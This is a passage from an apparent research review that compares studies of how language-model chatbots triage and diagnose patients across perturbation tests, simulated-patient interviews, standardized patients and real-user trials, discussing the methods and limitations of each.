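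Because a rewrite could have changed a case's clinical content, the MIT team repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, the models still lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B to 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o lost 3.6. The physicians gained 0.8, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the team selected cases for the stability of their recommendations. That selection does not explain why the models changed their answers on those cases.

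GPT-4o produced the rewrites, and some doubt remains about whether they are equivalent to the originals. A rewrite could make a patient sound noticeably sicker without changing a recommendation as coarse as yes or no. The team accepts that an unchanged recommendation does not prove the two versions equivalent.

In the Oxford study, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 points less often in conversation than when given the doctors' text. The colourful tone lowered its score by about 10 points in this test. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that tone alone would explain less than half of the Oxford gap.

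The most stable model in *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma-27B, was also the least accurate on the original cases. A model that sent every patient to a doctor would be perfectly stable, so robustness to rewording is of little use without accuracy. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and even more often after the cases were rewritten. In the 2025 study, by contrast, altered messages led to less care, so we can't assume that informal or emotional language pushes models towards under-triage.

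### Harder questions and fuller records

Two other studies from 2026 seem to show a similar weakness, although neither presents the same facts in different words. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave 125 questions from China's qualifying examination in prenatal ultrasound to three models, a chief physician with more than 15 years' experience and a less senior attending physician. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 16 matching questions correctly, and Grok-4 missed one. On 20 questions built around a clinical vignette, the scores were much further apart:

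| | Matching questions (16) | Vignettes (20) | Linked questions on one case (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief physician | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Attending physician | 94% | 65% | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 94% | 70% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 100% | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 60% | 91% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve knowledge well but are not ready to reason on their own. The vignette scores fit that conclusion, but the scores in the last column do not. The questions in that column come in series that gradually add information about a case, and the paper describes them as requiring sustained reasoning. All three models scored about 90% or more on them and did better than the attending physician.

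The vignette result is also based on few questions. The best model was five answers behind the chief physician, a difference too small to be significant on an exact paired test (p ≥ 0.06). The attending physician did about as badly as the models, so the vignettes may have been harder. To show brittleness, the researchers would have needed to ask for the same judgement in two forms.

In the Beijing study, *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, Ma, Chen and colleagues varied how much information the models received from 160 records of outpatients with low back pain. They first gave each model only the patient's main complaint, then a 33-item questionnaire filled in from the record.

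| | Main complaint only | Full questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, triage | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.1, triage | 75.6% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, diagnosis | 48.3% | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.1, diagnosis | 35.0% | 87.5% |

Triage had a narrower meaning here than in the other studies. The model did not have to judge urgency, only decide whether the pain came from the bones, joints or muscles and, if not, name the right hospital department. Three-quarters of the patients had a musculoskeletal problem, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 75%. DeepSeek's gain in triage could have been due to chance, but the gains in diagnosis were far too large for chance to explain.

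Ma and colleagues improved S in the chain and kept the model the same. ChatGPT's diagnoses improved by 52 points, as we would expect if missing facts were the main obstacle, so the study supports interaction failure more than brittleness. But it doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts, because the extra information was in a clinician's tidy wording and included examination findings, such as the response to raising a straight leg, that a patient at home could not be expected to volunteer.

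More facts did not always lead to the right diagnosis. Among 20 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that can damage the spine, DeepSeek recognised the disease in 11 with the full questionnaire, up from 9, and ChatGPT in 12, up from 11. The chatbots may have judged poorly, or the questionnaire may not have contained enough to identify the disease. Testing doctors on the same questionnaire alone could have shown which, but the surgeons who set the reference diagnoses had the complete records.

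### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai were testing it within days, and the results they published in February became the most disputed evidence on whether such products are safe. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers put each of the 60 vignettes to the chatbot under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and collected 960 responses.

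The chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers. On vignettes with a single correct answer, the chatbot was right 93% of the time for B and 77% for C, but only 35% for A and 48% for D. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), choosing C each time.

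Those 64 responses come from only four vignettes, covering a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot chose the emergency department all 128 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will progress. That would be a form of brittleness, with the model failing on less typical cases. But the chatbot got the diabetic emergency right in all 16 responses when given only the symptoms, so the inference rests largely on the asthma cases.

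In its explanation for the asthma case with measurements, the chatbot noted that the raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor ventilation. It then chose C, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It had the relevant fact and interpreted it correctly, so the error was in how it weighed a warning sign against reassuring ones, not in elicitation or medical knowledge.

Playing down symptoms had a smaller effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. On vignettes for which the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of responses that differed from the chatbot's baseline answer from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Those counts give a simple odds ratio of about 4.5; the published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. Thirty of the 32 shifted answers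 were still at a level the physicians accepted. Of all 40 shifts, with or without reassurance, 21 were towards less urgent care. On vignettes with one correct answer, reassurance had no significant effect, and neither did race, sex or obstacles to care.

The banner that directs people in crisis to a helpline is a clearer example of brittleness. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the vignette also listed normal laboratory results, which do not make such a patient safer. However, the chatbot chose the same triage letter in all 32 responses, so the inconsistency may come from whatever triggers the banner rather than from the model's assessment of the patient.

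### The argument over the prompt

Every result in the main test of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* came from one prompt template. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, and give one letter and a confidence score. The template also included the instruction "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose". The supplement also records that the product ran on a version of gpt-5-mini, which users could not change.

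One of the journal's reviewers thought no patient would write prompts like these and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had tried no alternative prompts and had required a letter so that other researchers could reproduce the scoring. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that the error rate was, if anything, too low, because real messages are less complete and less clear than their vignettes. The reviewer also said that if race, sex and the other variations hardly affect the output, the 960 responses do not amount to 960 separate tests.

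OpenAI's objection was similar to the reviewer's. A spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of a test affects how well models triage. The first version, from March 2026, covered five leading models and 17 scenarios. The models chose the right triage level 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time with messages written as a patient might write them. On an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could use their own words. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to answer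 with a letter. The team concluded that the format, not the models' capability, caused the failures.

That first study had serious limits. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction and may have included phrases that hinted at the answer. The patient-style messages also left out measurements, and the team removed the exam-style instructions and the answer format together, so it could not tell which mattered. Other models judged the free-text answers. The team tested general models, not the ChatGPT Health product, and every exchange was a single message and reply.

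### The re-run on the original cases

By October the team had added a stronger experiment, which had a different result. They gave all 60 Mount Sinai vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original wording and a rewrite with the same facts in a patient's wording, and asked for the answer as either a letter or free text. A physician checked the rewrites.

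| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The models scored best when the case was in a patient's wording and they had to answer with a letter. This is the table's most useful result on brittleness, because it comes from 2026 models and the rewrites kept the clinical facts. If a patient's way of writing confused these models, the third row should be worse than the first, but overall it is slightly better. The rewrites were complete and orderly, though, so they don't reproduce the omissions of real messages. Incomplete messages could still make the models do worse, which is half of the Mount Sinai argument.

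Free text had improved the models' results in the first study, but this time it did slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation improves triage. The table shows where the errors are in the four emergency vignettes. Each cell gives the number of answers that sent the patient to the emergency department, with two figures where the two judging models disagreed.

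| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original test | Six models, original wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic, with laboratory results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Diabetic, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
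| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The re-run used only the reference version of each vignette, without the 15 variations, so the second and third columns don't prove that better models have solved the problem, even where the vignette includes measurements. On those reference versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one case of the four, so the fair comparison is one answer in four against 17% for the six models. Four answers are too few to tell whether the product was worse than those models, and two runs per model are too few to show how consistent each model is.

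When a free-text answer fell short of D, both judges always scored it as C. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not measure them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they scored this advice as C. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers recommended a more urgent step depending on something the patient would have to check or watch for, and 37% asked the patient a question.

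The models failed the asthma case without measurements in every format, so format cannot be the main reason. Either all these models misjudge the case, or the label is too strict. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care for patients like those the chatbot under-triaged. The physician who audited the re-run disagreed with the emergency label for asthma and judged a same-day recommendation appropriate and safe for the symptoms-only case. That is the opinion of one physician, who is also an author of the re-run. Three physicians, who were also authors, set the original label using published guidelines. Further chatbot testing cannot resolve this disagreement, but a larger panel of independent emergency doctors could.

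### Is sensitivity to format a defence or a fault?

One argument in the models' defence is that people rarely ask a chatbot to reply with a single letter and no questions. If a model gives sound advice in ordinary prose but fails when it must use an answer code, the code requirement resembles the auxiliary factors that Millière and Rathkopf describe, such as having to answer "1" or "2" in a test of grammar. On this view, the 52% figure mixes clinical judgement with the ability to compress a conditional plan into one of four categories, which patients don't need a chatbot to do. Requiring a single letter also produced failures in March but removed them in October, so a single format can't be a neutral measure of competence.

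The letters in this test had plain meanings, though. D meant going to the emergency department now, and the patient has to decide whether to do that. We would worry about a doctor who told an asthmatic patient to go to hospital but ticked "within 24 to 48 hours" on a form about the same patient. This report's definition of brittleness includes failure when the format changes, so a model that goes from 0% to 100% on the same emergency is brittle. This matters in practice because a company that builds a triage service on a general model may well require its output in fixed categories.

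The defence is stronger when only the score has changed than when the recommendation has. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" could reasonably be scored as either C or D. Telling one patient to wait two days and another with the same illness to go to hospital immediately would be a real difference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in scoring from changes in advice, because each format produced a new answer. A better test would have the model write its advice once, then ask both the model and a panel of doctors to assign a letter to that text. If the letters disagreed, the problem would be in the coding, but if the model's free-text advice varied from run to run, the problem would be in its judgement.

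A medically sensible conditional plan may still be unsafe, because it leaves the last step to the patient, who has to own a meter, read it correctly and act on the result. Users in the Oxford trial had trouble picking the good advice out of a mixed reply. The prose answer may therefore improve M and lower U, and tests without a user cannot measure that trade-off.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format effect inside three small open models, again using the 60 vignettes. Asking for free text instead of a letter raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, from 55% to 72%. The same change lowered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy from 82% to 72%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. When the team shuffled which letter stood for which option, Gemma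 4B's score with letters rose to about 70%. Nothing about the patient had changed, so the original assignment of letters to options caused most of that model's lower score with letters. This is a form of brittleness, but one that would rarely matter to a patient.

The team also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. Once the models had read the case, the classifier scored 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Just before the models answered with a letter, the score fell to 0.87 for Gemma 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 12B and 0.53 for Qwen. The researchers take this and related measurements to mean that the format affects how the model produces its answer, not how it reads the case.

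This gives some support to the view that the models encode more information than their letter answers reflect, but less support than it first appears to. The case came before the format instructions, and these models process text in order, so their internal activity while processing the case had to be the same in both formats. The signal also faded by about the same amount when the models were about to answer in free text, so the fading cannot by itself explain why the two formats gave different results. A classifier can also detect information that a model never uses. When the team intervened on the internal features linked to format in Gemma 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed.

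### Errors that stay the same

A model can also be wrong without being brittle. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on Japanese symptom vignettes, using settings that made its answers nearly the same each time. The model still repeatedly failed to turn warning signs into suitably urgent advice. Such a model would score well for stability on a perturbation test. Like the asthma case without measurements, this result shows that failures of M include steady bias as well as sensitivity to wording.

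Newer models still make these errors, some much more often than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested answers to questions about breathing and the lungs. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All three also over-triaged in 5 to 7% of their answers.

A model's stated confidence doesn't help a user spot its mistakes either. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health's responses to the same vignette and found that its confidence scores did not predict which were correct. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports the same problem with messages written to contain every fact needed for the right decision. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23.

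## Tests in which the model must question a simulated or scripted patient

Simulated-patient tests hide most of the facts so that the model has to ask for them, whereas perturbation tests give it every fact and change only the presentation. Researchers take a written case with a known diagnosis and give it to a simulated patient, usually another language model. The simulated patient states a complaint, then answers questions in everyday language without giving away the diagnosis. The model being tested plays the doctor and asks questions until it is ready to name a diagnosis or runs out of turns. The researchers also show the same model the whole case at once and compare its two scores.

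Only S and M affect the scores, because no patient has to act on the answer. The drop between the scores measures how much accuracy the model loses by having to ask questions. Some of that loss may still come from M, because a model can collect the right facts but fail to combine them when they are scattered over a dozen replies.

In most of these tests, the model leads the interview because the researchers tell it to take a history. A good score shows that a model can ask the right questions when instructed to, but not that it will ask them when a worried user messages it.

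### Missing facts and scattered facts

CRAFT-MD is an early version of this design. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran it on 2,000 cases, most of them from US licensing-exam questions. They added two conditions that help explain the drop. In one, the model had to diagnose the patient from the opening complaint alone. In the other, the researchers rewrote the finished conversation as a single vignette-style paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed.

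| What the model saw | GPT-4, four answer options | GPT-4, no options | Mistral-v2-7b, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Summary of its own conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% | 51.3% |
| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% | 42.6% |
| Opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% | 44.8% |

With four options to choose from, GPT-4 scored about 19 points lower when it had to question the patient than when it was given the written case. Tidying up the conversation recovered only four of those points. The other 15, or 78% of the drop, were due to facts that never came up. Without options, missing facts accounted for 96% of the drop.

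Mistral, a much smaller model, did slightly worse after asking questions than it had on the opening complaint alone, yet it gained almost nine points when it read the summary. It had obtained useful facts and could not use them in the form in which they arrived, which is brittleness. (Without options, Mistral was right in under 7% of conversations, too few for a useful comparison.)

Some facts were missing because exam vignettes include findings that no patient would report, not because GPT-4 questioned the patient poorly. In one of the team's examples, a man in intensive care has a blistering rash, and the vignette records that the blisters withstood light pressure but broke under firmer pressure, which a doctor learns by touching the skin. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the CRAFT-MD method with neurosurgery board questions and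 again found lower accuracy in conversation, but accuracy improved when the model could also request objective clinical data from a second agent. The drop in accuracy from vignette to conversation therefore overstates how badly a model questions its patients, unless the test supplies such findings separately.

### Scores of later models

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to play the patient and another to report examination and test results on request. The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2024 and earlier. On 215 cases from the US medical licensing exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the right diagnosis 62.1% of the time and GPT-4 51.6%. Three physicians working under the same rules averaged 54%, with a margin of error of 28.5 points, which is too wide to show whether the models were better or worse than doctors.

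The team also found that GPT-4 had obtained 72% of the relevant facts in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but small, which suggests either that a few facts matter far more than the rest or that GPT-4 often got the case wrong even when it had enough information. Its accuracy rose from 25% with 10 turns to 52% with 20, but fell to 43% with 30, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to use.

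*MedRoundsQA*, from September 2026, tested more recent models and matched the two conditions more closely. Its team rewrote 1,387 exam cases as standard records with 24 fields, such as symptoms and history. Each of 15 models diagnosed the case from the record, then interviewed a simulated patient who answered from the same record. The model also received a brief chart note at the start and was never given answer options.

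| Model | Full record | Conversation | Drop in points | Share of recorded facts it elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 66.1% | 27.1% | 39.0 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 39.1 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 | 30% |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 24.8 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 | 24% |

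The drop was larger than GPT-4's in CRAFT-MD, so newer models still had the problem. Phi-4 had the smallest drop of the 15 models, but only because its accuracy was so low to begin with.

The share of recorded facts a model elicited (last column) does not predict its conversation score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 elicited three times as many of the facts as GPT-4o but was right less often, while Kimi-K2.5 was right most often after eliciting 14% of them. For most models, over 90% of questions were relevant to the case, but many relevant questions do little to tell one disease from another. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

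Three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 of the harder cases. They were right 48% of the time after an average of seven turns, while five models were right 27% of the time after twelve. So at least in the cases the physicians solved, the decisive facts were available to anyone who asked for them. The five models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not Kimi-K2.5, the best interviewer. The comparison also lacks the physicians' score on the complete records, so we can't tell whether having to ask questions lowers doctors' accuracy less than models'.

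### Why the consultations failed

The *MedRoundsQA* reviewers sorted 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash into four types. A consultation could have more than one.

| Type of failure | Share | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged or spoke generically despite having enough evidence | 40% | M |
| Never asked the decisive questions | 30% | S |
| Gave too broad a label, such as a syndrome | 13% | Mostly M |
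| Produced no usable diagnosis | 9% | M, though possibly a fault of format |

The third row is uncertain because the reviewers judged these labels against what the case supported, and some of the supporting facts may not have come up in the conversation. Even so, failures at M seem to outnumber failures at S by up to two to one. In CRAFT-MD, by contrast, missing facts explained most of GPT-4's drop.

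The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of failures. CRAFT-MD explains the accuracy lost by moving to conversation, while the 943 failures also include cases that the models could not have solved even from the full record. GPT-4o was wrong on 32.5% of the records and 68.5% of the conversations, so if it failed in conversation on every case it had failed from the record, 47% of its failed conversations were not caused by having to ask questions. The figure is about the same for the other two models. Among the remaining failures, unasked questions could well be the largest cause. Giving each model a tidy summary of its own failed conversation, as Johri and colleagues did, would show whether it had enough evidence.

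It is also doubtful that hedging should count as a failure, because a doctor who has only talked to a patient should often name two possible diagnoses and order a test. The scoring required a single diagnosis, and the models gave one more readily when they had the full record.

The patient's way of speaking had a smaller effect. The team gave the simulated patients different levels of education while keeping the underlying record the same, and accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated. The test did not isolate wording, because the persona also changed which facts came first. In a heart-failure case, the less educated patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model settled on a stomach complaint without asking for the other relevant facts. The more educated patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which prompted the model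 to ask about breathlessness when lying down.

The most recent models tested this way ask fluent questions but still leave much out. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 people who had been in critical care. An AI evaluator scored each consultation on a five-point scale, deducting points for faults that physicians had defined in advance.

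| | Questioning skill | Coverage of the facts | Handling of unclear answers | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.87 | 2.71 | 2.78 | 2.69 |
| GPT-5 | 4.95 | 2.89 | 2.75 | 3.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 2.48 | 3.22 | 3.55 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4.85 | 2.85 | 2.61 | 3.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.91 | 2.98 | 2.76 | 2.99 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the diagnosis score rose by almost a point, while coverage fell slightly. A better diagnostician may need fewer facts, so lower coverage is not always a fault. However, GPT-5.5 neglected the patient's past medical history in 93% of cases, and a doctor would look there for something like the unmentioned diabetes in the ketoacidosis case described earlier. Nearly all the models also failed to follow up an uncertain answer in more than 90% of cases. Critically ill patients have longer histories than most people who consult a chatbot, so these rates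 may be lower with ordinary complaints.

### Real questions and unreliable answers

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, used messages from real patients instead of a simulated one. They collected exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer the public's questions, and replayed 238 of them to five models. The models answered each patient message rather than interviewing anyone, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the physician's. The physician had answered from the same text, so this is close to the comparison in which clinicians read what a user wrote.

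GPT-5 did best of the five models, with 41.2% of its answers fully correct, 47.5% partly correct and 11.3% wrong. An answer counted as fully correct only if it gave the same urgency and next steps as the physician and included every warning the physician had given. A second physician might also have missed some of these, but the study has no second physician's score for comparison.

GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first message to 59 on the third, and the other models declined too. One possible reason is that a model's early mistakes mislead it later. Another is that the patient's second message was a reply to the physician, and may make less sense after the model's answer. Munnangi and Savage tested both by replacing the model's earlier replies with the physician's. GPT-5's score on the third message then fell from 59 to 50. They conclude that follow-up questions are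 harder, which makes the decline weak evidence that conversation itself confuses a model. The further drop may also reflect the loss of useful information in GPT-5's own answers, which were about six times as long as the physicians'.

Patients also say things that are untrue or inconsistent. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, searched four sets of English and Chinese consultations, some real and some role-played, and found 692 in which the patient contradicted themselves, stated a medical falsehood, arrived with their own diagnosis or resisted the recommended care. One parent said in a single message that the baby had started on a little millet porridge and that it had not started on any solid food. The researchers cut each dialogue off at the message in question and had 11 models write the doctor's next reply.

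Most replies were acceptable. GPT-5 failed in 2 of the 692 dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10, GPT-4 in 22 and the small Llama-3.1-8B in 68. These are minimum counts, because human reviewers checked only the replies that GPT-4o had flagged. The models had the most trouble with contradictions. GPT-4 mishandled 13 of 91, typically by accepting one of the two statements without asking about the conflict. The patient caused the confusion, but one question from the model would have cleared it up, so the failure is at S and is partly the model's.

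When Li and colleagues let the failed conversations continue with a simulated patient, the models corrected only 4 of 189 mistakes. A warning in the prompt about all four kinds of failure reduced failures but increased needless corrections. By GPT-4o's count, GPT-4's failures fell from 30 to 1, while its needless corrections in 352 ordinary dialogues rose from 3 to 45. GPT-5's failures fell from 3 to 1, and its needless corrections rose from 1 to 6.

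The researchers also inserted 50 abnormal measurements into real dialogues, modelled on a patient who reported a blood sugar of 800 (several times the normal level) and thought it was under control. GPT-4 let 31 of them pass, compared with 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had received the crucial fact in these cases, so the failure was at M. The models differed so much that a general statement about how chatbots cope with mistaken patients would be misleading.

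### Trained people as patients

A standardized patient is a trained person who presents a scripted illness. Medical researchers have long used standardized patients to check the quality of clinics, and in China these patients have now also consulted chatbots. The chatbot has a real conversation with a person, but that person has memorized the facts and answers every question consistently, which removes most patient error.

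In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) had standardized patients consult ERNIE Bot 3.5, a free chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, 384 times between December 2023 and April 2024. Half the consultations concerned asthma and half unstable angina, a dangerous form of heart pain. In February 2025 the team repeated the scripts with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care providers in the city of Luohe, in 40 consultations each.

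| | Essential questions asked | Correct diagnosis | At least one unnecessary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 20.3% | 77.3% | 91.9% |
| Primary care providers | 37.1% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.6% | 100% | 100% |

These diagnostic scores are far better than those the same kind of model achieved with simulated patients, probably because the cases were easier. The asthma patient first complains of intermittent wheezing and coughing, which is almost the definition of the disease. ERNIE Bot asked only 5% of the essential asthma questions and still named asthma 78% of the time. Having to question the patient need not lower accuracy much when the opening complaint already points to the answer. *MedRoundsQA* has the same pattern across a wider range of cases. With up to 12 turns, Kimi-K2.5 solved 54% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard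 ones.

*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians*, a larger field experiment in Henan province, found similar results with the same two illnesses. Physicians made the correct diagnosis in 30.6% of 248 consultations, against 94.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 99.2% for DeepSeek R1. The chatbots could offer several diagnoses and were marked correct if any of them was right. Counting only the first diagnosis lowers their scores to 76.2% and 87.5%, still far above the physicians'.

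The size of that lead depends partly on the marking. The answer key for angina lists "myocardial ischemia" as incorrect, although angina is the pain caused by myocardial ischemia (a poor supply of blood to the heart muscle), so a physician who gave that answer had understood the problem but got no credit. The marking does not explain the asthma result, where the physicians were right 4.8% of the time. The comparison is weak evidence about doctors elsewhere, but it is relevant to patients whose alternative to a chatbot is one of these clinics.

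The chatbots' main weakness in these experiments was their prescribing, which a diagnosis score alone would not have measured. ERNIE Bot recommended inappropriate or potentially harmful medicines in 57.8% of consultations and ChatGPT-4o in 67.5%, compared with 20.0% for the primary care providers. Si and colleagues note that the chatbots also ordered more tests and prescribed more medicines overall, and that the proportion that was unnecessary was similar to the providers'. The total matters more to patients than the proportion, because they pay for each test and take each medicine.

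The trained patients also made the chatbots' job easier than the public would. In a sample consultation from Henan, a 58-year-old man reports severe chest pain and DeepSeek replies with a numbered list of questions. A standardized patient answers each question in such a list, but Ramesh and colleagues found that ordinary people could be overwhelmed when a chatbot asked many questions at once.

### How lifelike are simulated patients?

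The simulated patient determines what evidence the model can get, so *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls it "part of the measurement instrument". In *AgentClinic*, GPT-4 as the doctor scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient and 46% when Mixtral, a weaker model, did. Patients played by GPT-4 tended to volunteer more. When asked about recent infections, one mentioned two colds and a stomach bug, whereas GPT-3.5's patients often just repeated the question in their answer. The *MedRoundsQA* team restricted its patients to information in the record, and switching the model that played them changed GPT-4o's accuracy by at most two points. Strict rules make a test more repeatable but remove much of what makes real patients difficult.

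Many checks on simulated patients test whether their replies match the case. *TeleMedBench* (2026), for example, counts a reply as accurate if it states something the record covers and contradicts nothing there. The parent with the millet porridge would fail that check. Such a check ensures that the model under test has a fair chance of finding the answer, but it doesn't measure whether real people talk like the simulated patients.

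Other checks test whether simulated patients sound real. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and found the patients' lines clinically plausible, including those of patients instructed to be vague. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), people asked to tell GPT-4o's replies from human ones did worse than chance on the GPT-4o replies. But those replies were more formal and more uniform in vocabulary, while the human ones varied more in emotion. Each line can be believable even if the patients as a group are too much alike. This lack of variety matters more here than believability, because a claim that a model is robust depends on the whole range of patients.

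In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. They found that patients varied in how they communicated and expressed emotion, and criticised developers for relying on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate.

Designers can make simulated patients difficult. Some of the patients in *ResidencyRL* (2026), a simulated clinic for training models, have an emergency but play down their symptoms, blame something harmless and resist advice to call an ambulance. The designers still have to decide how common such patients are, and the model playing the part may not follow its instructions. When Schmidgall and colleagues studied gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to do so in 25 of 215 dialogues.

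Simulated patients answer clearly and patiently, which makes them easier to interview than real ones. But a patient who reveals only what the doctor asks for is harder to diagnose than a talkative one, and exam cases are rarer and more complicated than most complaints. The leading models' scores of 25 to 42% in *MedRoundsQA* could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well they would question the public.

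Johri told Harvard Medical School that a more realistic test should better predict how well a model would perform. Checking this requires running simulated and human users on the same cases. The Oxford team did so, and the results with simulated users did not predict which cases people would find hard.

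## Studies with patients who have real symptoms

Scripted participants and simulated patients cannot reproduce what people leave out when they describe their own symptoms to a chatbot. Studies with real patients include these omissions, but nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers have to find out later what a doctor concluded, and they can do so only for people who see a doctor and report back.

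The largest study of this kind is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which recruited Fitbit app users across the United States between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. Participants could report a health professional's diagnosis straight after the chat or, if they had not yet seen anyone, two weeks later. Of these participants, 1,228 reported a diagnosis that the researchers could use.

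### One model, five ways of asking

All five versions ran on the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They differed only in their written instructions.

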